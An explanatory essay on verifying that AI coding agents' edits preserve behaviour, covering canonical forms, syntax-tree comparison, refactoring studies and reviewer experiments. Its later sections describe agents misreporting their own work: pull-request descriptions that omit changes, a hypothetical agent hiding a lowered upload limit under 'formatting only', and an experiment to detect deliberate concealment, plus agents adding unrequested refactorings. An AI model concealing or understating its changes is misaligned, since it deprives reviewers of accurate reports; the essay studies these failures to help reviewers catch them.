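{"replicas": 5.0, "country": "\u004eO"}
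```

becomes

```json
{"country":"NO","replicas":5}
```

because \u004e is another way to write the letter N.

A program can hash a file's canonical form, which is an advantage over comparing parsed content. If the file's owner signs that hash, the signature remains valid after somebody adds a blank line or reorders the keys. A checker then needs only the new file and the recorded hash, even if the old file no longer exists.

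However, no single set of rules suits every program. Because the scheme sorts keys, it won't detect a new key order that breaks a deployment tool. It keeps the order of lists, so it treats a reordered list of allowed countries as a change even if the order doesn't matter. It writes 5.0 as 5, although Python loads these as different types. It also requires numbers that fit in double precision. The identifier 2⁵³ + 1 doesn't fit, and an implementation that rounds it instead of rejecting it will give it the same canonical form as a different identifier. Finally, JSON has no comments, so converting service.yaml to JSON would remove its licence warning before the comparison began.

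### Declared equivalences in Terraform and Argo CD

"1m" and "60s" are still different strings in canonical JSON, even if both mean one minute, so someone who knows what the setting means has to declare them equal.

Terraform, a tool that creates servers and other infrastructure from configuration files, can check whether two forms of a setting mean the same thing. It keeps a record of the settings and works with each cloud service through a plug-in called a provider. A cloud service may return a setting in a different form from the one it received, which Terraform would normally treat as drift, meaning a change that somebody made outside Terraform. According to *Custom types*, part of the documentation from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, whoever writes a provider can prevent this false alarm by adding a function that tests whether the two values are semantically equal. If the function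 returns true, Terraform keeps the old value.

The documentation's main example compares two timestamps, 2026-10-07T12:00:00Z and 2026-10-07T14:00:00+02:00. They are the same moment in different time zones, so the function returns true. The sample code ignores parsing errors, on the assumption that a validation step has already rejected invalid text. The sample is written in Go, where a failed parse returns a fixed default time, so without the validation step any two invalid timestamps would count as equal.

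For a server or other resource, Terraform runs the function only when it refreshes its record and when it compares the result of an update with the plan. It doesn't use the function to compare a user's new configuration with the existing record. *Semantic Equality, SetAttribute, and configuration changes*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, reports that changing "1m" to "60s" in the configuration still triggers an update. An agent that tidies a duration in a Terraform file could therefore trigger an update to live infrastructure, even though the provider's author has declared the two values equal.

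The post describes a similar problem with sets. If the configuration contains both "1m" and "60s", the cloud service may merge them into one value, and Terraform then reports drift because the set has changed.

A declared equality may also hold in only one direction. Another forum discussion, *Can Semantic Equality Check in Custom Types be Asymmetrical?*, points out that the function always compares the old value with the new one, in that order. If "5" means any release in the 5 series, a provider could accept "5.2" in place of an old value of "5" but reject "5" in place of an old value of "5.2". Such a rule can be useful, but it is not an equivalence relation, so accepting a change doesn't imply that reversing it is safe.

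Argo CD keeps the programs on a Kubernetes cluster in line with files in a Git repository, and reports any difference between the two. An administrator can tell it to ignore particular fields, such as the number of replicas when another program adjusts that number to match demand. This rule is much coarser than Terraform's because it ignores every change to the field, so it would hide a change from 5 replicas to 0 as well as one from 5 to 6. By default, the rule affects only the comparison, so Argo CD still writes the number of replicas from Git when it next applies the files.

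Kubernetes can write the same quantity in several ways, such as 100m and 0.1 for a tenth of a processor. For custom object types, an administrator can tell Argo CD which fields contain such quantities, and Argo CD then compares the amounts instead of the text.

### Syntax trees

For program code, a checker can compare syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program fit together. The tree for 1 + 2 * 3 is an addition whose second part is a multiplication. Writing 1 + (2 * 3) gives the same tree, but (1 + 2) * 3 gives a different one.

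In its safe mode, the Python formatter Black compares the tree of the original code with that of the reformatted code. Its documentation allows three exceptions:

- Black cleans up the whitespace in docstrings, which are pieces of text that describe a function or class. Python includes them in the tree.
- It may add or remove parentheses in a del statement, which deletes variables. This changes the tree but not what the statement does.
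- It may move comments, including type comments, which state what kind of value a variable holds. Python can include type comments in the tree, but they don't affect how the program runs.

The exception for docstrings depends on how programs use them. A Python program can read its own docstrings while it runs, so one that printed the length of a docstring would behave differently after Black had trimmed its whitespace. Black's developers allow the change because every use of docstrings at runtime that they know of cleans up the whitespace anyway.

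A check that ignores whitespace in docstrings could also easily miss a mistake. For example, Black's *Change Log* records a fix that stopped the formatter from converting form feeds, an old control character for starting a new page, into line breaks inside docstrings.

Python's syntax tree doesn't include ordinary comments, so deleting them all would leave the tree unchanged. But many harmless rewrites do change the tree, such as renaming a local variable or replacing x = x + 1 with x += 1 for a number. Matching trees are therefore good evidence that the code does the same thing, but different trees are weak evidence that it doesn't.

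A tool that compares syntax trees will report a change when an agent renames a variable, even though renaming is more than reformatting and leaves the code's behaviour the same. OpenReplay's *Reviewing AI-Generated Code with Difftastic* doesn't make this distinction clear when it recommends such a tool as a quick way to find out whether an agent changed behaviour or only reformatted the code.

### When the checker reads the file differently

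Even a correct comparison can give the wrong answer if the checker uses a different parser from the real program. For example, the checker might read an unquoted NO as text while the program reads it as false.

Two parsers can give different results even when one is meant to copy the other. In one project that Hong and colleagues studied, an agent translated a YAML parser from the programming language Go to Zig. The original accepts a comma as the decimal separator in a timestamp, so it reads 2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z as a time, while the new version reads it as text. The researchers' test suite didn't include this case, and its author would have had to know an obscure detail of Go's time library to think of it.

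The safest way to check an edit to a settings file is to parse the file with the program that uses it. Some programs can print the settings they have loaded. OpenSSH's remote login server, for example, does this when an administrator runs it with the option -T. Comparing the output before and after the edit avoids any disagreement between parsers. However, the output includes default values, so the comparison won't reveal that an agent has deleted a setting equal to the default.

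A checker can also go wrong by ignoring whitespace. Many tools for comparing text have this option, because spacing has no effect in most programming languages. In Python and YAML, however, indentation determines structure. Consider this loop:

```python
for order in orders:
    total += order.price
    send_invoice(total)
```

If an agent removes the indentation from the last line of a loop, the program may send one invoice after the loop instead of one per order. The command `git diff -w`, which ignores whitespace, shows no difference between the two versions. The same mistake in a YAML file can move a setting under a different heading. More diffs went wrong when the patch tool ignored spacing, which Davineni attributes to the fact that indentation carries meaning.

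This problem arises when a tool applies the same whitespace rule to every kind of file. Comparing syntax trees or parsed content avoids it, because the parser discards only the whitespace that has no meaning in the file's language.

### How often refactorings pass the tests but change behaviour

Refactoring means changing the structure of code while keeping its behaviour. Developers usually check the result by running tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests can accept a rewrite with an entirely new structure, but they provide evidence only about the inputs they use. Suppose a service runs five copies of itself when nobody has specified a number:

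```python
def replicas(n):
    if n is None:
        return 5
    return n
```

An agent simplifies the body to `return n or 5`. The new version still returns 5 when n is missing and 3 when n is 3, so tests of those two cases pass. But Python treats 0 as false, so the new version returns 5 when n is 0. If an administrator sets replicas to 0 to shut the service down, five copies will start.

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how often code rewritten by language models behaves differently from the original. They gave six models 364 short Python programs and functions from three standard collections, and asked for a faster version and a simpler version of each. They told the models to return the original code if they couldn't change it safely. After excluding results that didn't compile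 or took too long, they had 3,538 refactorings.

They compared each refactoring with its original by differential fuzzing, which means running both on many automatically generated inputs. They used 2,000 inputs for a function and 1,000 for a whole program, and counted a refactoring as non-equivalent if even one output differed. They then checked which non-equivalent refactorings passed all the tests supplied with the collection.

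| Collection | Average tests per problem | Refactorings | Not equivalent | Share of those that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22%) | 21% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25%) | 22% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32%) | 22% |

Of the refactorings, 933 (26%) changed behaviour, and 202 of these passed every test. The share that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Requests to simplify the code led to changed behaviour about as often as requests to speed it up. APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed a similar share of the faults, perhaps because many of the tests cover the same parts of the code.

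A developer is more likely to want to know how much to trust a refactoring that has passed its tests. If every refactoring that survived the fuzzing also passed the tests, then 202 of 2,807 passing refactorings, or about 7%, had changed behaviour. The true figure for these programs could be higher, since fuzzing, like the tests, tries only some inputs. It could be lower if the fuzzer generated inputs that the original code was never meant to handle, although the researchers used manually checked rules to prevent this. The models are also old, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and CodeLlama is older.

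Newer models still make such mistakes. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested six current agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on speeding up existing software without changing what it does. Each new version was compared with the original on hidden inputs, including its error messages and exit codes as well as its returned values. When the agents kept the same programming language, 86.5% of attempts passed every check. When they had to rewrite a package in another language, only 32.6% did. One rewritten library for network addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks but broke some rarely used rules about address ranges.

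These percentages don't show how many faults escape ordinary tests, because the hidden inputs were the test. Hong and colleagues provide better evidence. Of their 520 attempted migrations, 88 passed both the audit and all the fixed tests, which average more than 6,000 per project. The researchers then gave six other coding agents an hour each to find a difference between each of these 88 migrations and its original. A difference counted only if an agent could supply a program that repeatedly passed on the original and failed on the new version. The agents found a difference in 60 of the 88 (68%), typically within 17 minutes.

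This is far higher than 7%, but a whole project has many more behaviours to preserve than a short function, and agents that search for differences are more thorough than random inputs. Some of the differences may not matter to anyone. In one case, the rewritten web server handled a request differently from the original only when the request contained an extra space before a particular field. That was still a change in behaviour, and thousands of tests hadn't revealed it.

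Ordinary test suites have similar gaps. When Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 artificial bugs in agents' code, the benchmark's own tests missed 23% of them. They cite Dristi and Dwyer's study as one reason for checking behaviour beyond the tests. Differential fuzzing can fill some of these gaps. Setting it up used to take a lot of manual work, but *DIFUZZI (2026)*, from the same line of research, automates the process.

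Tests can also fail when behaviour hasn't changed. *SemaDiff (2026)* notes that unit tests often depend on structural details that a refactoring changes. If a test calls an internal function by name, renaming the function makes the test fail, even though the program still works the same for its users.

### Formal equivalence checking

A formal checker tries to prove that two programs agree on every input. A common method is to turn the programs into formulas P and Q and search for an input x such that

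P(x) ≠ Q(x).

An SMT solver is a program that searches for values satisfying such a condition. *SOVER (2026)*, which applies the method to mathematical optimization problems, explains that any solution the solver finds is a concrete counterexample, while a proof that no solution exists shows that the two versions are equivalent within the chosen theory. For the replicas function, the solver would find n = 0, which the tests had missed.

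A proof that a rewrite kept the meaning has to match how the machine computes. Suppose a rewrite replaces (x × 2) / 2 with x. In ordinary arithmetic, the two are equal for all whole numbers. But if a program stores numbers in 8 bits, which can hold only 0 to 255, then 200 × 2 wraps around to 144, and half of that is 72. The rewrite changes the result from 72 to 200, even though it is provably correct in ordinary arithmetic.

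Loops are also hard to check, because the number of repetitions may depend on the input, so the checker can't write out every step. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean (2026)* presents Trivet, a tool that checks rewrites made by LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. A language model helps write each proof, and a separate program called Lean verifies it, so a faulty proof can't certify a bad rewrite. Trivet can prove some rewrites that Alive2, the leading tool based on an SMT solver, can't prove in practice, but it covers only code without loops and a restricted class of code with them. Most software projects also read files and communicate over networks, so for now formal checking is more useful for small pieces of code than for an agent's entire patch.

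### Why no checker can decide every case

Better tools can't remove this limitation entirely. Wang and colleagues note that equivalence is undecidable for programs in general, citing a 1953 paper by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice. This means that no checker can always finish and always give the right answer. To see why, take any program P that needs no input, and define two functions of a whole number n:

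A(n) = 0

B(n) = 1 if P finishes within n steps, and 0 otherwise.

Both functions always finish, since B runs P for at most n steps. They are equivalent exactly when P runs forever, so a perfect equivalence checker could determine whether any given program finishes.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always correctly predict whether another program will finish. If such a program H existed, one could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would loop forever if H predicted that it would finish, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever, so H would be wrong about D either way.

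The example also shows why testing can reveal a difference but not rule one out. If P finishes after a million steps, every test up to n = 999,999 will pass, and the test with n = 1,000,000 will distinguish A from B. If P never finishes, every test will pass, but however many are run, they won't establish that the next one will pass too.

A checker that always answers "accept" or "reject" must therefore reject some harmless rewrites or accept some harmful ones. A checker could instead answer "unknown" in difficult cases, but someone would still have to decide whether to keep the rewrite.

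The limit concerns program behaviour, so it doesn't prevent exact checks of configuration files. The parsed contents of two versions of service.yaml are finite, so a program can compare them completely.

When some mistakes are unavoidable, which kind is preferable depends on what the user asked for. If the user told the agent to leave the file alone, wrongly rejecting a harmless rewrite does little harm, because the agent can restore the original text. Wrongly accepting a harmful one could change how the service runs without anyone noticing, so a failed or inconclusive check is reason enough to undo the rewrite. If the user asked for a refactoring, rejecting every rewrite that isn't proven to keep the meaning would prevent most of the work, so the user may reasonably accept some risk and rely on tests and review.

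## Substantive changes hidden inside reformatting

A person reviewing an agent's edit usually reads a diff, which marks a line that lost two spaces the same way as a line with a different number. If an agent reformats a file and changes a setting in the same edit, the reviewer has to find the changed setting among all the lines that were only reformatted.

### One altered limit in 200 lines

Suppose a file called limits.yaml has 200 settings under the heading gateway, each indented by four spaces. An agent reduces the indentation to two spaces and describes the edit as "formatting only". It has also changed the largest upload that the gateway accepts from 250 megabytes to 25. The diff looks like this, with most of the lines left out:

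```diff
-    timeout: 30
-    max_upload_mb: 250
-    retries: 3
     (197 more removed lines)
+  timeout: 30
+  max_upload_mb: 25
+  retries: 3
     (197 more added lines)
```

Every line in the block changed, so Git prints all the removed lines before the added ones, which puts the old and new upload limits 200 lines apart. A side-by-side view would put them next to each other, but it would also highlight 199 other pairs. A style checker would report nothing, because the new file is valid YAML and the limit is still a whole number. A test would fail only if it uploaded a file of between 25 and 250 megabytes.

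A spot check is unlikely to catch the change. If the reviewer compares 20 of the 200 pairs at random, there is a 10% chance that the altered pair is among them. Otherwise, the reviewer sees only differences in spacing and reasonably concludes that the description is accurate. If the agent had altered 50 values, the same check would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one.

The label "formatting only" probably makes the changed limit even easier to miss. Reviewers have a reason to skim a diff that should change only formatting, and its first screen seems to confirm the label. A reviewer checking indentation may also look mostly at the left edge of each line, while the number is at the right.

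This is reasoning rather than an experimental result, and one related experiment gives some reason for caution. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the experiment, in which Spadini and colleagues showed reviewers a comment pointing out one bug and expected them to overlook other kinds of bugs, but the reviewers did not. However, those reviewers knew from the comment that the code had faults, whereas reviewers who read "formatting only" have a reason to expect none.

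### Experiments on mixed and large changes

Researchers call a set of edits tangled if it mixes changes with different purposes, such as a bug fix and reformatting. Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, inspected 453 changes from four open-source projects and found that 78 of them (17%) dealt with more than one issue. Some contained a small edit with a large effect. In the chart library JFreeChart, one commit set a field to true instead of false, and another added a missing pair of parentheses that reversed the result of a condition. Both commits had the message "Synchronised with 1.0.x branch".

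Another of their examples, from the build tool Ant, began as a harmless renaming:

```java
public void setForce(boolean forceOverwrite) {
    this.forceOverwrite = force;
}
```

The developer had renamed the method's input from `force` to `forceOverwrite` but left the old name on the second line, so the method no longer stored the value it received. The developer soon fixed the mistake and noted that no test seemed to catch it.

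Experimental evidence is mixed on whether splitting a tangled change makes such mistakes easier to find. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues gave 28 professional developers and graduate students about 100 changed lines in seven files of a Java game. The changes combined a refactoring with a new feature and contained three planted defects. Half of the participants received everything as one pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project), and the other half received the refactoring and the feature as two separate ones.

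| | One mixed request | Two separate requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time in seconds | 853 | 802 | 0.66 |

The total of 42 is 14 reviewers times three defects. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Reviewers of the separate requests raised fewer false alarms but didn't find more defects. Even the false-alarm result is based on only seven comments, and the researchers didn't adjust for having run several tests. Both groups missed more than half of the defects, and only one of the 28 reviewers found the third defect. Di Biase and colleagues suggest that splitting might matter more for larger changes or for people who review many changes a day. In Tao and Kim's own user study, participants understood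 split changes significantly better in about the same time.

The evidence about size is more consistent. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review one small change and two larger ones with planted defects. The developers found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change than in the larger ones. Those with more working memory were also somewhat better at finding defects that required them to combine information from several places in the code. A reviewer who has to remember the old upload limit for 200 lines may face a similar difficulty, although the experiment didn't test this.

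A file's position in a review can also affect whether reviewers find a defect in it. Fregnan and colleagues had 106 developers review five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last, and switched those two files for half of the participants. One defect was a wrong limit, much like the one in limits.yaml: the code started a discount at membership level 3 instead of level 2. The odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. If 50% of reviewers found it in the first file, for example, about 26% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other defect, a missing instruction in a list of shipping rates.

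Together, these experiments support keeping a diff small more strongly than they support splitting it by purpose. Reformatting limits.yaml turned a one-line change into a 400-line diff. But di Biase, Baum and Fregnan didn't hide a defect among reformatted lines in their experiments, so their results can't show how often a reviewer would miss the new limit.

Many changes get no review. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Faros AI, which sells analytics for software teams, compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use and found that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review when AI use was highest.

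### Refactorings that agents mix into other work

A refactoring is supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so a reviewer may read it less closely than a bug fix. Agents sometimes add a great deal of refactoring. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to remove three lines of unused code and produced 16,881 lines of changes in 89 files. Another agent, which only had to raise a timeout in an unreliable test, added so much refactoring that the project's developers replied, "Please limit the changes to absolute minimum."

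Tian and colleagues measured how common this is in 3,691 patches for 128 reported issues in Java projects. The patches came from three agent frameworks running 12 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the issues was a refactoring request. A detection program found at least one refactoring in 21% of the agents' patches, compared with 37% of human developers' patches for the same issues. The developers also averaged more refactorings per patch, 1.75 against 0.66. The two extreme cases are therefore not typical.

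The researchers then examined the quality of the agents' refactorings. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged largely the same set of patches. Each assessed whether a refactoring was necessary for the fix and whether it was safe, meaning that it kept the code's behaviour and structure consistent.

| Verdict | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and safe | 32% | 35% |
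| Necessary but unsafe | 22% | 7% |
| Unnecessary but safe | 12% | 17% |
| Unnecessary and unsafe | 34% | 41% |
| Patches that needed refinement | 561 of 787 (71%) | 399 of 791 (50%) |

A patch needed refinement if the judge found at least one unnecessary or unsafe refactoring in it. The two unsafe rows add up to 56% for DeepSeek and 47% for Gemini. For each model, about half of the edits that should by definition have preserved behaviour apparently didn't reliably do so.

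These verdicts warrant some caution because the judges differed by more than 20 percentage points on the share of patches that needed refinement, and the researchers didn't check the verdicts against a large set of human judgements. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written some of the patches it assessed. The models that wrote the patches are now old, and all the code was in Java. The detection program looks for structural edits such as renaming a variable or moving a class, so the figures don't cover reindentation.

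Many unsafe refactorings are also easy to notice. Patches with a refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling, after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, patch size and several other factors. In one case, an agent correctly repaired the JSON library Gson but also replaced the top of a source file with part of an unrelated test. The patch didn't compile until another model removed the stray text, and then it passed every test. A compiler reports that kind of damage immediately, but it wouldn't report a limit changed from 250 to 25.

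### Descriptions that leave out part of the change

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied how well agents describe their own work. They collected 23,247 pull requests by five agents and gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

The first part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The second checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The third checks whether the wording fits the type of task. The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as a clear mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below it. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

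Two of the researchers also labelled 600 pull requests by hand to test the detector. Its precision was 0.742, so about 74% of the requests it flagged were real mismatches. Its recall was 0.548, so it found only about 55% of the mismatches in the sample. If both figures held for the whole collection, the true number would be

406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550,

or 2.4% of all the pull requests. That is only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover a range of scores, and the mix in the whole collection is different.

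More importantly, the detector couldn't have found the altered upload limit, because it doesn't compare individual values with the description. An edit that reindents limits.yaml would get the same score whether or not the limit had changed, since the description, file type and number of changed lines would all be the same. The 1.7% is therefore weak evidence of how often a reformatting contains an unreported change.

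The researchers classified by hand 432 pull requests whose descriptions partly or clearly mismatched the changes, sorting them into eight types. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, and in 22.0% it understated the scope by omitting significant changes. Among the refactoring pull requests in this sample, understated scope was the most common fault, at 40.5%. The sample includes only faulty descriptions, so this figure doesn't show how often agents understate their refactorings overall. It does suggest that when the description of a refactoring is wrong, an omission is a likely reason.

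Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. They may have noticed the mismatch, or the work may have been poor in other ways. The researchers advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of these requests were probably unfinished. An omission in a finished, plausible reformatting would be much harder to notice.

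### Accident, careless labelling and concealment

A reviewer who finds the new upload limit under the label "formatting only" can't tell from the diff how it got there. The agent may have miscopied the number while rewriting the file. It may have lowered the limit on purpose, perhaps because a test kept failing on large uploads, and then carelessly left the change out of its summary. Or it may have chosen the label so that the reviewer wouldn't look closely.

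The agent's log often shows whether a change was an accident or was intended but carelessly labelled. If the log contains a command that edits max_upload_mb, or a remark about large uploads, the change wasn't a copying error. Running the task again can also help, because a change that the agent made for a reason should recur on the same line. Copying errors should tend to fall on different lines each time, although some lines may be harder to copy.

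Concealment is harder to establish because carelessness could equally explain a single omission. Stronger evidence would be that the agent omits a change more often when the reader can't check the diff. A researcher could test this by repeatedly giving an agent a finished diff that contains the altered limit and asking for a description. In half of the runs, the researcher would tell the agent that the reader will also see the diff, and in the other half that the reader will see only the description. A merely careless agent should omit the limit about equally often in both groups, while a careful one should mention it more often when the reader has only the description. If the limit were missing from 10% of the descriptions in the first group and 60% in the second, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

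The diff has to be the same in every run. If the agent also made the edits, it might work more carefully when it expected somebody to check them, and so have fewer accidents. Researchers could also compare how often the agent fails to report changes that a reviewer would reject with how often it fails to report equally large changes that a reviewer would welcome. These experiments measure an agent's general tendency, so they can't show why one particular limit changed.

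Both Tian and colleagues and Gong and colleagues studied finished work, and neither group ran a comparison of this kind. Their figures show how often refactorings looked unnecessary or descriptions didn't match, but are not evidence that any agent meant to deceive a reviewer.

Which remedy would work depends on how the substantive change got into the reformatting. A tool that edits only the requested value prevents most copying accidents. A program that writes the summary from the diff makes careless labels less of a problem. If the agent may be concealing a change, the reviewer needs a check that the agent can't alter and that doesn't rely on anything the agent wrote about its own work.

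### Reformatting the old version before comparing

One such check removes the layout changes from the diff. If the agent only reformatted the file, then running the same formatter on the old version should give the same text. Let F be the formatter. The reviewer compares

F(old file) with F(agent's file),

and reads only the lines that still differ. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the old file from the version history, along with the formatter's settings as they were before the agent's edit. The agent may have changed those settings in the same patch.
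2. Run the formatter on a copy of the old file. Then load the original and the copy with the parser that the real program uses, and confirm that the typed values are equal and the comments are still there.
3. Run the same version of the formatter, with the same settings, on a copy of the agent's file.
4. Compare the two formatted copies line by line.
5. Review every remaining difference as if the agent had submitted nothing else.

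For limits.yaml, the 400 changed lines shrink to two:

```diff
   timeout: 30
-  max_upload_mb: 250
+  max_upload_mb: 25
   retries: 3
```

If the agent ran the formatter and changed nothing else, step 3 leaves its file unchanged and step 4 shows no difference. Step 3 is still useful because an agent may have laid out the file by hand. Hiding whitespace changes in the original diff would also have exposed this limit, but in YAML it can hide a change in nesting. A proper YAML formatter keeps the nesting, so step 4 would still show such a change.

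Step 2 is easy to skip, but comparing the old file with its own formatted copy reveals whether the formatter itself removes meaningful content, before anyone relies on it. Step 4 can't detect a change in the agent's file if the formatter makes the same change to the old file. Suppose the old file contains `version: "1.10"` and the agent's file has lost the quotation marks, so the service now reads the version as the number 1.1. If the formatter removes quotation marks it treats as unnecessary, both formatted copies contain `version: 1.10`, and step 4 finds no difference. Step 4 also misses lost comments if the formatter deletes comments.

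The procedure also has limits that extra steps can't remove. If the agent moved a block of settings to another part of the file, most formatters won't move it back, so the whole block stays in the diff. A longer value can make the formatter wrap a line differently, which leaves a few layout changes around the real one. Both problems give the reviewer more to read, but they don't hide a changed value. Some file formats also have no reliable formatter.

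Tao and Kim's method doesn't need one. They ran an ordinary text diff and a second diff that compares syntax trees, which leave out layout. If T is the set of lines in the text diff and S is the set of lines in the syntax-aware diff, then

formatting-only lines = T \ S,

which means every line in T that isn't in S. In a 200-line example like limits.yaml, S would contain the line with the limit, and the other 199 would count as formatting. Their program then grouped the remaining lines by whether they depended on one another or changed in a similar way. It divided 54 of the 78 mixed changes (69%) exactly as three human evaluators had. In one JFreeChart commit of six changed lines, it separated the bug fix from a formatting change and from the removal of an unneeded keyword.

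Subtraction fails more dangerously than reformatting does, because if the syntax-aware tool overlooks a change, the line isn't in S and goes into the group that the reviewer plans to skip. An edited comment can end up there too, if the syntax tree omits comments. Tao and Kim's program left some harmless edits among the lines to review, because it couldn't recognize on its own that removing the same unneeded keyword in several places was trivial.

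### Separate commits and what they can't guarantee

An agent can make review easier by putting the reformatting in one commit and the new value in another. The reviewer can then run the formatter on the old file, confirm that the output exactly matches the first commit, and read the second commit in full. If the formatting commit also contains the new upload limit, the output won't match. Without that check, separating the commits only makes a hidden change harder to notice, because a commit labeled "formatting only" looks safer than a mixed one.

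Refactorings are harder to separate, because one part of a change may depend on another. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program chooses a storage system by looking up a default name in a list. One edit replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the list, and another makes the same change to the default name. If the edits go into separate commits, the program fails after the first commit, in either order, because the default name isn't in the list.

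The researchers split 131 large patches, written by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, into sequences of commits. With four existing methods, 20.6% to 37.4% of the sequences had at least one version that wouldn't run. Their own method, RucTangle, tests each version and reorders or merges commits until every version runs. Here "runs" means only that the project's tests load, and some of them may still fail.

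A sequence of runnable commits helps to locate a fault. Git can test a version in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat, so it needs about three tests to search eight commits. Jiang and colleagues used this method on 453 agent patches that had broken previously passing tests, and asked two other agents to repair them. Given the split history and the suspected commit, one agent succeeded on the first attempt 31.3% of the time, up from 26.9%, and the other 36.0%, up from 30.8%. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of smaller commits from that of being told which one to suspect, and it measured repairs by agents, not reviews by people.

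Commit messages could also mislead the agents. In one attempt, an agent kept reconsidering a correct repair because it conflicted with an inaccurate message. A formatting commit's message is more useful if it gives the formatter's name, version and settings, because a reviewer can then rerun the formatter instead of trusting the words "formatting only".

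## What users mean by "leave it alone"

Rerunning a formatter can show that an agent changed only the layout of a file, but not whether the user minds. The instruction "leave the rest alone" has at least three plausible readings:

- Under the strict reading, the agent may not write to it. Every byte outside the requested change stays the same, and the agent doesn't save any other file.
- The content reading protects settings, quotation marks and comments but allows changes to the layout, such as blank lines, extra spaces and the width of the indentation.
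- The behaviour reading protects only what the system does. The agent may change anything in the file as long as the programs that use it work as before.

Suppose an agent changes replicas from 5 to 4 in service.yaml and adds a blank line after the comment. The blank line violates the strict reading but not the other two. If the agent also puts country before version, it violates the content reading too. Removing the quotation marks from "1.10" violates all three if the service then looks up release 1.1.

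The behaviour reading usually allows the most changes, but it can require an edit that the strict reading forbids. For example, a user might ask an agent to upgrade the service to a release that renames the country setting to market, and add "leave service.yaml alone". If the agent leaves the file untouched, the new release won't find the country. If the agent renames the setting, the service keeps working but the file changes. Unless the agent can make the new release accept the old name, it has to find out which reading the user meant before upgrading.

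### Five reasons for the instruction

Users often give the instruction without a reason, although the reason would help to settle which reading they intend.

| Likely reason | What the user wants to protect | Reading that fits |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor has recorded the file's hash | the exact bytes | strict |
| The setup is fragile, and nobody knows what reads the file | anything that might matter | strict |
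| Somebody has to review the diff | the reviewer's time | strict, except for changes the diff doesn't show |
| Another team owns the file | that team's decisions | content or strict |
| The service is stable | its current behaviour | behaviour |

A user may want a file left alone because it is fragile, and might say "don't touch that file, it took us a week to get it working". This user can't tell the agent which changes are safe, because nobody knows why the setup works. An agent that answers "I only changed the spacing" is assuming that spacing doesn't matter, which neither it nor the user knows.

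Other users want a small diff. The content reading doesn't protect them, because it permits edits such as reindenting 200 lines, which does them a lot of harm even if it never affects a program. Saving a file with the same bytes does them no harm, although it changes the file's timestamp.

When a user wants something left alone because another team owns it, they could mean only the value or the whole file. A legal department that chose "NO" for country probably cares about the value and not the spaces around it. But some teams have to approve every edit to their files, so even an added blank line gives them another request to review.

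Only the last reason clearly favours the behaviour reading, and none of the five requires the content reading in every case. All five are plausible, but the list doesn't show how common each one is among real users. It does show why a few words of explanation can help more than emphasis. For example, "Leave the rest alone, the auditors have the hash" rules out adding a blank line, which "LEAVE THE REST ALONE" doesn't do.

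### The case for the strict reading

One argument for reading "leave service.yaml alone" strictly is that it names the file and makes no exception for its layout. Similarly, an employee told to leave a colleague's desk alone shouldn't tidy it, even if every paper stays on the desk. However, people also use file names loosely. Someone who says "service.yaml is wrong" usually means that a setting is wrong. The wording is therefore good evidence for the strict reading but doesn't prove it.

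A second argument for the strict reading is that an agent can follow it without knowing every observer that might detect a change of form. Agents rarely have that knowledge.

The strict reading is also easier to correct if it is wrong. A user who would have liked a blank line can ask for it later, but if the agent adds one that breaks a script, someone has to trace the failure to the blank line before fixing it. The agent can ask before doing more, and a question such as "May I also line up the values?" takes the user a few seconds to answer.

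These arguments are hard to rebut for the change from 5 to 4. The task requires only one new character, so an agent that follows the strict reading gives up only the tidying. The argument about asking is weaker than it seems, because it assumes that the user reads the question carefully before answering.

### The case for a looser reading

Many projects run a formatter whenever somebody saves a file. Users there know that saving may change the layout, and they may not think of this as a change. If service.yaml already follows the formatter's rules, the agent can run the formatter without affecting anything else in the file. If it doesn't, the next colleague to save the file will reformat it anyway, so the agent only delays the change by not running the formatter.

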